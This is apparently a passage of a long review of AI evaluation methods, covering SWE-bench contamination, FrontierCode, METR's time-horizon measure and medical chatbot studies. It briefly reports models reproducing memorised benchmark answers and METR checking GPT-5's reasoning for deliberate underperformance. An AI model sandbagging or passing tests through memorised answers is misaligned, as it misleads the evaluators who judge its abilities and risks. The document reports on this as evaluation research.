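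OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers in training. It had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each item for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some items. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the description didn't mention, and GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced it. Higher scores could therefore reflect more exposure to the benchmark instead of more skill. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and recommended SWE-bench Pro.

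OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation. Its audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too. The best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must pass at least a third of the broken ones. Some have tests so incomplete that a partial fix passes. To pass others, a model would have to guess or remember what the tests require. OpenAI called for new benchmarks that experienced developers build for the purpose.

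### Whether checkable work improves fastest

In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei argued that how easily people can train AI to do a task depends on how easily they can verify the result. If a program can check thousands of attempts quickly and reliably, developers can reward the good ones. On this view, a format like SWE-bench both records progress in fixing bugs that tests can check and makes that progress easier than progress in, say, designing software that people will enjoy using.

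The speed of improvement on SWE-bench Pro fits the argument, although flawed tasks may have inflated the scores. METR's larger study is a more direct comparison because it evaluated the same models on the same issues using both test scores, which a program can check, and adjusted merge rates, which it can't. The merge rates rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores, but this is weak evidence. The standard error was 5.5 points, and when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to about 4 points, with a standard error of 12.

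Other results fit this pattern less well. METR found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, which the tests don't score. Formatting is among the easiest things for a program to check, yet 11 of the 15 patches in METR's first study had formatting or similar errors. An easy check seems to help only if a developer chooses to include it in training. Language models also learned to write fluent prose, which has no answer key, largely by imitating human text.

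The pattern is also hard to observe, because progress is easy to see on tasks that a program scores, while equally fast progress elsewhere may go unrecorded. Companies would have worked on coding agents even without SWE-bench, because programmers pay for them. But OpenAI itself writes that flawed evaluations can affect research priorities, which suggests that developers do use these scores to decide what to work on.

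If Wei is right, the effect could matter beyond programming. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that current benchmarks for automating AI research mainly cover software engineering, rather than coming up with ideas or choosing between them. They also suggest that AI might speed up capabilities research more than safety research, because safety is harder to measure.

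The argument would be much weaker if language models could reliably judge qualities that tests can't measure. METR notes that the gap between test scores and human review would then be less of a barrier, since developers could also reward documentation or readability. FrontierCode uses language models as judges for part of its scoring.

### Grading for a merge

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, released FrontierCode in June 2026 to measure whether a maintainer would merge an agent's patch. More than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They also listed criteria for each task, including blockers, which a patch must meet for a maintainer to accept it.

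A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of criteria it meets, so a patch that meets criteria worth 70% of the total weight scores 0.70. A model's average score is therefore never higher than the share of its patches that clear every blocker.

Hidden tests still check whether the code works, but other methods cover some of what METR found missing:

- The agent's own tests must fail on the original, broken code. A test that passes there hasn't detected the problem.
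- A program checks that the patch doesn't alter files it has no reason to touch, or change too many lines.
- A language model compares the code with written standards for style and design.
- For complex tasks, a language model adapts the hidden tests to the names and wording that the agent chose, so that a patch like the one for pylint needn't fail.

Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer false positives (bad patches accepted) than SWE-bench Pro. To achieve this, task writers tried to get deliberately poor solutions past their own criteria, and wrote valid alternative solutions to make sure these passed.

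Still, a blocker can be debatable, as one of their own examples shows. The task is to add a helper function that prints warnings and to use it everywhere in the program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line and printed the rest directly. The user sees the same text either way, but if somebody later changed the helper to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line would go there, so the patch fails. Many maintainers would object to this code, but it is less clear that it deserves the same score as a patch that doesn't work at all. METR's maintainers also turned down nearly a third of the human fixes that their own projects had merged.

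FrontierCode 2.0, released in October 2026, draws on 55% more repositories and adds work on security and speed. Its tasks have 43% more blockers. Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness, such as whether an agent that reads about a bug in one part of the code also fixes the same bug in a similar part. Compared with version 1.1, the new version separates models much more clearly:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Points lost |
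|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Claude Opus 5.5 was the best model in Cognition's comparison, and the scoring rule implies that at least 45.5% of its patches cleared every blocker.

FrontierCode changes the tasks as well as the scoring. Its developers chose tasks by hand, including some that began as informal requests, and the first version covered three times as many programming languages as SWE-bench Pro. Its task descriptions are about a third as long as SWE-bench Pro's, so an agent has to work out more of what the maintainer wants. These choices bring back some of what SWE-bench filtered out, including vague requests and code changes that never had adequate tests, but the agent still produces a single patch.

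The wider coverage comes with higher costs and less openness. A program could collect thousands of items for SWE-bench, while Cognition's 150 tasks, at 40 hours each, take at least 6,000 hours of expert work. Cognition also keeps the tasks private so that models can't learn them in training, which means outsiders can't inspect the criteria. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels that version "not enough info".

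Maintainers don't read the patches during scoring, either. The criteria are a prediction of what maintainers would accept. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged. Cognition attributes many of these differences to errors its reviewers found in the merged changes, so its standard may be stricter than everyday practice. Having maintainers review a fresh sample of patches without seeing the scores, as METR did, would show how accurate the prediction is.

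Cognition wants agents that can work without "repeated corrections or clarifications", and its benchmark, FrontierCode, measures that. But good programmers sometimes ask what a request means before writing code. ATIS counted such questions as errors, and FrontierCode gives no credit for them. FrontierCode also doesn't test how an agent responds when a maintainer sends a patch back with comments. METR thought that agents might be able to fix many of the patches its maintainers rejected if they had better instructions or feedback, so an agent that responds well to review could be more useful than its score on either benchmark suggests.

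## METR's time horizon, one number for agent progress

When a benchmark like SWE-bench Verified saturates, its successor starts a new scale, and nobody can say whether 45% on one test is better than 80% on another. METR has tried to solve this by using a unit that isn't tied to any one test. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) rates each task by how long a skilled person needs to do it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which it should succeed about half the time.

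Human time here measures a task's difficulty, so an agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours. METR's page of published estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### From human time to a horizon

The first suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They took people anywhere from a second to 30 hours.

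| Task | Human time |
|---|---|
| Say which of four files is a shell script | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a program that converts data files, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Make a tool for testing trading strategies 30 times faster | 8 hours |

METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to do most of the tasks and timed them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Each agent then attempted each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks with a graded score, METR set the pass mark at human performance.

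The next step is to fit a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. For an imaginary agent it might be

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(6 − log₂ t))

where t is the human time in minutes and p is the chance of success. Since log₂ 64 is 6, a 64-minute task makes the exponent zero and p equal to 1/2. This agent's 50% horizon is therefore 64 minutes.

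| Human time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 98% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 64 minutes | 50% |
| 128 minutes | 27% |
| 8 hours | 5% |

The same curve gives an 80% horizon of about 24 minutes. Real agents' curves fall more gently, and Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% ones. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, lists GPT-5's horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%.

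A model's chance of success on an individual task as long as its 50% horizon can be far from 50%. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) has a horizon of 2 seconds, and its o3 (2025) has one of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of the horizon against release dates and found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. They trust this slope more than any single model's horizon. If the suite's two-hour tasks are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long, which raises the whole line but barely changes its slope.

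### What a task must look like

To enter the suite, a task must be self-contained, with instructions that a stranger can follow and a success criterion that a program can check. One person must be able to do it alone, because METR times individuals. It must also be a single piece of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each do one.

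These conditions make it fair to compare people with agents, because both generally get the same instructions and tools. They also exclude much of what people do at work. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks rarely have automatic scoring. Real tasks also often involve dealing with others, limited resources, conditions that change during the work, or a need for very high reliability.

METR warns that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI can automate all jobs. Its tasks come from a few fields, and most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. Its studies of human code review support this warning, since maintainers would reject many patches that pass the tests.

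The human times also describe people who are new to the work. To see how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues asked outside contractors to make changes to METR's code that its staff had already made. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The agents did as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours.

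### Whether the trend holds for other work

Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether a task was novel, had limited resources or took place in a changing environment. Among tasks of similar length, agents did worse on the messier ones. But they improved at about the same rate on messier and cleaner tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. This supports the trend, but even the messiest tasks had automatic scoring, so the finding doesn't cover work that can't be scored that way.

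METR also applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, where the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for models from 2024 on METR's own tasks. Differences in how the human times were obtained may explain the gap. SWE-bench's times are annotators' estimates of how long an issue would take an engineer who has spent a few hours with the code. For the easiest issues, these estimates were too low compared with how long METR's contractors took. This shortens the horizons of weaker models, so the later rise looks steeper.

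In follow-up work on other domains, METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizon lengths. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If they vary by a factor of a thousand, an agent with a two-hour horizon in one kind of work has a seven-second horizon in another.

For some work, human time may be a poor measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that METR found little correlation between human time and AI success on video understanding. Mertens and colleagues (2026) found that human time also predicted AI success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) praises human time as a "common currency" for very different tasks, but notes that AI struggles with some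 simple spatial puzzles and quickly does other tasks that would take people an extremely long time.

The trend also depends on whether models can write out their reasoning before answering. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested models that could not, and found that the models' time horizon doubled only about once a year.

### Running out of long tasks

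In January 2026 METR moved to a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. Within weeks, the suite was nearly too easy to measure Claude Opus 4.6. The model's 50% horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite. METR's Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that only 19 tasks were longer than eight hours and that the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

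With so few long tasks, the estimate depends heavily on how METR analyses the data. In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) tried several reasonable alternatives and one artificial test:

| Change | Effect on the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Use only the private tasks | Falls from 12 hours to about 7 |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | Falls from 12 hours to 9 |
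| Fit a different kind of curve | Falls by up to about 35% |
| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | Falls by roughly 10% to 15% |
| Correct for errors in the human times | Might fall by about 30%, but anything from 0% to 60% is possible |

The second row looks paradoxical because doing better on easy tasks would give the model a shorter 50% horizon. The model had failed a few very short tasks, and the logistic curve can fit those failures only by sloping more gently, which means it falls to 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures the curve is steeper, so the 50% horizon drops to nine hours while the 80% horizon nearly doubles.

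METR (2026) called the enlarged suite "nearly saturated" in its February progress report. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but timing people on them takes many hours. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts totaling 2,529 hours. On the two sets of longer tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, and only successes produce a usable time. METR typically has about four people attempt each task. Four attempts at a task that takes a month of working hours (167) would take up to 668 hours, over a quarter of the original suite's total, and might give two usable times. The suite would also need many such tasks, including some that the best agents fail, to locate the task length at which their success rate falls to 50%.

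METR can ask an expert to estimate a task's length instead, and it does this more as the suite grows. It relied on estimates for 21 tasks in the first suite, about one in eight. In the larger suite, according to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of tasks had no valid human timing. Estimates are easy to get but rough, and METR thinks about one in five is off by more than a factor of four.

Money wouldn't solve the whole problem. Cotra points out that projects lasting months can usually be divided into pieces that different people do in parallel. An agent that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore make progress on projects of almost any size. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because dividing up a project well is itself a long task. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring how long a project would take a large team rather than one person.

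METR released a new version of its time horizon in November 2026. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new version adds more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take humans much longer, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. The full title of METR's own account of the results, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

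### How people use the number

Kwa and colleagues made the first forecast by extending the trend line to tasks that take a month of working hours, which gave a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031. They warned that a real forecast would be less certain, because the trend could change or fail to carry over to real work.

Others have used the horizon to test forecasts. The scenario *AI 2027* included an accelerating curve of progress. When GPT-5's 80% horizon came out at 25 minutes in August 2025, a reader in tdo's thread called it strong evidence against that curve, which reached four hours by the end of the year. The reader seems to have been right, because in 2026 Chan and colleagues still gave the best model's 80% horizon as 1 hour 10 minutes. Cotra's forecast, by contrast, was too low. In January 2026 Cotra's median forecast for the best 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, but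 by March Cotra had raised it to over 100 hours, while doubting that METR could build a suite able to measure a horizon that long.

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (August 2025) used changes in the doubling time to revise a forecast of when artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can, will arrive. The doubling time had fallen from about 185 days in 2024 to 135 in 2025, so progress was faster than before but short of the jump that some arguments had predicted. The forecast goes well beyond what METR measured, since METR's suite is mostly software tasks.

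METR also evaluates some models for their developers before release. Its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how it assessed whether GPT-5 posed a risk of catastrophic loss of control. Besides measuring the model's abilities, METR used AI to review its reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance, and asked OpenAI to complete a checklist to make sure the results weren't misleading. These checks matter because a short time horizon is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could. Even a long horizon doesn't by itself show that a model is dangerous.

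*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls the chart a key reference for the *International AI Safety Report*, a large review of research on AI's abilities and risks. Nguyen and Fithian write that the chart helped start a campaign to slow AI development, whose supporters include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and US Senator Bernie Sanders. Chan and colleagues, who advise companies and governments on tracking the automation of AI research, cite the time horizon as evidence of what models can do but recommend using several measures together, such as how researchers spend their time and how often AI makes high-stakes decisions.

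### One line for many abilities

The case for a single trend line is fairly strong within software. No ordinary benchmark could have compared GPT-2 with o3, because questions easy enough for GPT-2 would be too easy to measure o3's ability. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, also independently reanalysed the data to allow for failed human attempts and uncertain human times, and the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. Individual horizons were less stable, and a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual differences between people, could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. Whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people remains untested, and if it did, the doubling time itself could be wrong.

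Nguyen and Fithian raise a subtler problem with the unit. They allowed the relationship between human time and difficulty to curve, rather than assuming a straight line, and found that tasks taking humans 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. They also estimated each model's general ability on the suite without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, these estimates almost matched METR's horizons. The chart may therefore be a good index of software ability even where hours are the wrong unit.

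The trend line is a much weaker guide outside software. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people often share the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR says on its own page that the number can't show this. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, METR's chart implied horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

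That comparison probably exaggerates the problem. Naam converted scores on another index into horizons, so METR had not measured these values directly. Company staff also know their own code, so if the companies' figures reflect how long those staff would take, the 5-to-18-fold difference between contractors and maintainers could explain much of the gap. Still, the gap is a good reason not to treat hours on the chart as hours of a company's work.

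It is less clear whether the time horizon steers what laboratories build. Most of the tasks are private, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on any of the public ones. There is better evidence that the chart has influenced forecasters and campaigners, who had no comparable trend line for abilities such as negotiation or scientific judgment.

METR's November update begins to test some of the missing abilities. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These early results cover a few tasks, but they suggest that models' judgment lags behind their coding. These tasks also required a different format. METR's researchers had to score the evaluation designs themselves because no program could measure whether they were useful.

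## Medical questions, with models tested alone and with real users

METR's original tasks leave out work that depends on other people. Medical advice is work of this kind, because a person has to describe their symptoms and then decide what to do about the reply. Researchers have tested how well language models help with this using examination questions, conversations with a simulated user, and conversations with real people. The same models can perform very well in one format and appear to be no help in another.

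### Examination questions

Doctors' licensing exams provide ready-made multiple-choice questions with agreed answers. According to VentureBeat's *Just add humans*, GPT-4 could answer 90% of US licensing questions correctly in 2023. But an exam question describes the patient in a doctor's words and includes all the details needed to answer it.

Triage, deciding how urgently someone needs care, is closer to what the public wants from a chatbot. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health chatbot, recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. In their test, the chatbot had to choose one of four letters, from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), and couldn't ask questions. According to *Medical Economics*, OpenAI objected that the product is designed for conversations in which patients can answer follow-up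 questions.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave five models the same asthma emergency 25 times in each of two answer formats. All five recommended emergency care every time when they could answer in their own words. When they had to pick a lettered option, GPT-5.2 chose the right one 4 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never did, while two Claude models were right every time.

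Free answers sometimes scored worse, though. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also ran six models on the original study's 60 cases, rewritten as messages a patient might send. The models scored 78.7% with free answers and 84.4% when they had to reply with a letter. On the four clear emergencies, half of the free answers counted as not urgent enough. All of these recommended same-day care, which the scoring treated as "within 24 to 48 hours". Many answers also made the advice to seek emergency care depend on something the patient had to check first. A single-message test can't score that properly because the patient never replies.

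### The same scenarios with and without people

*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised study that compared evaluation formats using the same medical scenarios. The researchers preregistered the study and published the results in *Nature Medicine*. They recruited 1,298 online participants, selected to represent the UK's adult population.

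Doctors wrote ten scenarios, covering conditions such as a cold, anaemia and gallstones. In one, a 20-year-old student develops a crippling headache on a night out, and it hurts to look down. The scenario also mentions regular drinking and stressful exams as distractions. The student has a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain, and needs emergency care.

Participants played the patient. They had to name the conditions they might have and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. A panel of doctors had agreed on the right answers. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine.

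Bean and colleagues also gave the scenarios directly to the models, then tested them with simulated participants. A separate language model played each participant. It read the scenario, chatted with the model being tested and gave a final answer. The researchers instructed it to use plain language and not to use medical knowledge or make up symptoms.

| Who answered | Named at least one relevant condition |
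|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Simulated participant using a model | 60.7% |
| Real participant using a model | At most 34.5% |
| Real participant in the control group | 47.0% |

The figures for simulated participants and the control group come from VentureBeat's account of the 2025 preprint. In Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, said that the control group's lead in naming conditions was statistically meaningful.

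The models were worse at choosing what to do, such as where to go for care, than at naming conditions, even when tested alone. They averaged 56.3% on their own, while participants using them scored less than 44.2%, no better than the control group, according to Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026). Llama 3 named a relevant condition in 99.2% of direct tests but recommended the right action in only 48.8%, according to The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*.

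### Where the right answers were lost

GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of direct tests but in only 65.7% of its conversations with participants, and at most 34.5% of participants' final answers included one. Roughly half of the drop therefore occurred before the model had suggested a relevant condition, and the rest occurred afterwards.

The transcripts show how participants' descriptions contributed to the first half. One participant with the gallstones scenario told Command R+ about severe stomach pains after a takeaway, but not where the pain was or how often it came. The model suggested indigestion, and the participant gave that as the answer.

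The advice also depended on how participants worded their descriptions. Two participants described the student's headache to GPT-4o, and both mentioned a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever" and got advice to seek help immediately. The other wrote "terrible headache" and got a reply suggesting a migraine and rest in a dark room. The difference in wording mattered because doctors treat a sudden onset as a warning sign of this kind of bleeding, but a doctor would have asked how quickly the pain began.

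*Bot-ched advice* (Blackburn, 2025) describes other conversations in which the model suggested the right condition and the participant dropped it. Participants don't deserve all the blame, because the models suggested 2.2 conditions on average, often mixing good and bad suggestions, and people without medical training had little basis for choosing between them. The Decoder reports that participants took up about 1.33 of these and that only about a third of their choices were correct. The scoring also favours longer lists, since one relevant condition is enough.

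The researchers inspected only 30 conversations by hand, so these examples are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

### Scripted patients and older models

The participants weren't ill, so it isn't clear whether real patients would have done better or worse. Someone who has gallstones knows where it hurts and has a strong reason to read the reply carefully. But real patients may also be frightened or embarrassed, and nobody has written out their symptoms for them.

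The Decoder also points out that participants used the models without the instructions that companies give their consumer chatbots. It adds that the study included no reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The models tested were state of the art in late 2024. Mahdi replies that the models already had the medical knowledge and that the problem was how they interacted with people. That is a good reason to doubt that higher exam scores would help, but newer models might be better at asking questions or at making urgent advice hard to miss.

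These objections limit what the study can show about today's chatbots. They matter less for its comparison of formats, because the models and scenarios stayed the same. Anyone who had relied on the direct test would have badly overestimated how much these models helped people.

### Studies with real symptoms

In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots on people with symptoms of their own. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app completed a conversation with one of five chatbot versions, assigned at random. One version let the user lead, as consumer chatbots usually do. The other four sought more information, using either standard medical questions or questions the model chose. These four were about 28% more accurate on average than the user-led version.

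This supports Bean and colleagues' explanation that users often don't know what to say. It also suggests that having the chatbot interview them could help. Breda and colleagues write that all major consumer chatbots still let the user lead the conversation. Exam questions may have contributed, since they supply every detail at once and give no credit for asking. But companies may simply have found that people want quick answers.

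SymptomAI's lists of possible diagnoses were also right more often than clinicians' lists. The comparison covered 517 people who had reported a diagnosis from a clinician. Other clinicians read the conversations and wrote their own lists, though they might have done better if they had been able to ask their own questions.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE system with 100 patients at a primary-care clinic in Boston. Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent-care appointment, and the system sent the conversation to the clinician they were due to see. Eight weeks later, doctors looked up each patient's final diagnosis in their records. AMIE had listed the right diagnosis or something very close for 88 (90%) of the 98 patients who attended their appointments, and had put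 it first for 55 (56%). Doctors who didn't know who had written each plan rated AMIE's and the clinicians' plans as similar in overall quality, but found the clinicians' more practical and cost-effective.

These results are encouraging, but neither study measured what Bean and colleagues measured. Both scored the system's diagnoses rather than the decisions people made after reading them, and neither had a comparison group without AI. The patients in the AMIE study had already booked appointments, and clinic staff had already decided that these patients didn't need emergency care. The study therefore can't show whether AMIE would have helped the student with the headache decide to go to hospital.

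Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, studied 802 US adults who used chatbots to prepare for an appointment. They conclude that chatbots can safely help people prepare, especially when the chatbots follow a structured sequence of steps. Clinicians' assessments did not correlate significantly with the participants' own, so which chatbot looks best could depend on who does the scoring.

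Chatbots that interview people have probably reduced the loss from incomplete descriptions. But none of these three studies compares the decisions people make with and without a newer model, so they can't show whether the gap Bean and colleagues found has narrowed.

### Why patients rarely become part of a shared test

*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) catalogued 11,628 publications on language models in medicine from January 2023 to June 2026. Only 296 (2.5%) had a randomised, controlled or prospective design, and 84 of those were randomised controlled trials.

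The AMIE study shows how much work even a small trial takes. A doctor watched every conversation live, ready to step in if a patient was at risk. The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent-care visits during the study, but only 140 eligible patients agreed by phone to take part. Because recruitment was slow, the researchers raised the payment from $25 to $50. The hospital's ethics rules excluded patients known to be pregnant, and the researchers left out mental-health problems because nobody had validated AMIE for them. Staff also removed identifying details from every transcript by hand. Another laboratory would have to repeat nearly all of this to test its own chatbot.

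Differences between people make results hard to compare across laboratories, as researchers in TREC's Interactive Track found, and mean that studies need many participants. Suppose people name a relevant condition 35% of the time with one chatbot and 40% with another. If each person handles one scenario, a study needs nearly 1,500 people per chatbot to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is more than Bean and colleagues recruited in total.

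Measuring effects on people's health takes even more participants. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in Kenya in which clinicians, not patients, used a language model. Among 9,691 patients, treatment failed for 2.2% of those whose clinicians had the model and 2.0% of the rest. After adjustment, the estimate favoured the model, but the difference was not statistically significant, so a trial of this size could not confirm or rule out a modest benefit.

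Results also date quickly. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that the median randomised trial evaluated a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint. They attribute this mainly to researchers' choice of models, because 62% of the trials had tested a model family that its developer had discontinued. Among studies of families still in development, trials were no further behind than other studies, though that comparison included only 22 trials. Researchers could therefore make trials more current by planning to switch to the newest model before starting. Only half of the randomised trials specified the model version precisely enough to identify the model tested.

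### Simulated users and ImpactBench

Simulated users avoid most of these problems. A laboratory can rerun thousands of conversations whenever a new model comes out, without recruiting patients or putting them at risk. In Bean and colleagues' study, simulated users also reproduced some of the difficulty of working with real people. The score fell by 34 points when the model had to rely on a simulated participant instead of seeing the scenario directly, and by at least another 26 points with real people.

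Studies of simulated users outside medicine have found similar problems. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same tasks. The simulators were more cooperative and more alike than the people, gave more information at the start, and objected less often when something went wrong. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on customer-service tasks. Using a different model to simulate the user changed the tested system's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Simulation also underestimated systems' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones, so adjusting every score by the same amount wouldn't correct the error.

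*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, October 2026) is the most ambitious attempt to build a shared format for evaluating AI's effects on people. It collects 809 measures of how a chatbot should or shouldn't behave, covering physical health as well as areas such as learning and relationships. A language model plays a teenager or an adult in a six-turn conversation with the chatbot, and another judges whether the chatbot showed the behaviour. Across ten models and 48,540 conversations, the chatbots showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the harmful ones in 53.1%.

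The format lets researchers compare chatbots on behaviour that exam questions miss, and experts can propose new measures without knowing how to build a benchmark. When experts reviewed a sample of the automatic judge's decisions, their majority view agreed with the judge 83.3% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

The drawback is that ImpactBench doesn't involve real users. It could credit a chatbot for asking where the pain is or urging someone to go to hospital, but it can't show whether a real user would have answered clearly or followed the advice. Bean and colleagues' participants lost most of the right answers at those two points. Reiter wants more studies that directly measure how chatbots affect people's lives, ideally with real patients, but expects most evaluations to keep using simpler and cheaper methods.

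## What surveys of many benchmarks find about concentration and coverage

Individual cases can't show how common their problems are, because people write most about benchmarks that became famous or went wrong. Several groups have therefore counted which datasets researchers use and which risks or jobs benchmark questions cover. Their results can change a great deal depending on which benchmarks they count or how they sort them.

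### A few datasets from a few institutions

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, studied which datasets AI researchers used. Their data covered 43,140 papers from 2015 to 2020, according to a summary by Koch (2023), in *Reduced, Reused, and Recycled*. They grouped the papers by task and measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022) reproduces their plots of it over time. If xᵢ is the number of papers that use dataset i, n is the number of datasets and x̄ is the average number of papers per dataset, then

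G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

G is 0 when papers use every dataset equally often, and it approaches 1 when nearly all papers use the same dataset out of many. With four datasets, G is 0 if each has 25 uses and 0.60 if one has 85 uses and the others have 5 each.

Koch and colleagues found that research on a given task was concentrating on fewer and fewer datasets. They also found that datasets introduced by researchers at twelve institutions accounted for more than half of recorded uses.

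Many communities also borrowed datasets that others had built for something else. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reports that in computer vision, more than 70% of the datasets in prominent papers came from other domains. Borrowing saves a lot of work, but the data still reflects choices its designers made for another purpose.

Researchers can compare methods directly only if they use the same data, so any successful benchmark will produce a high Gini coefficient. Concentration is therefore not a fault in itself, but it means that whatever a popular dataset fails to test also goes untested in most research on that task. A dozen institutions are in a position to introduce such gaps.

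### Whether benchmarking produced a monoculture

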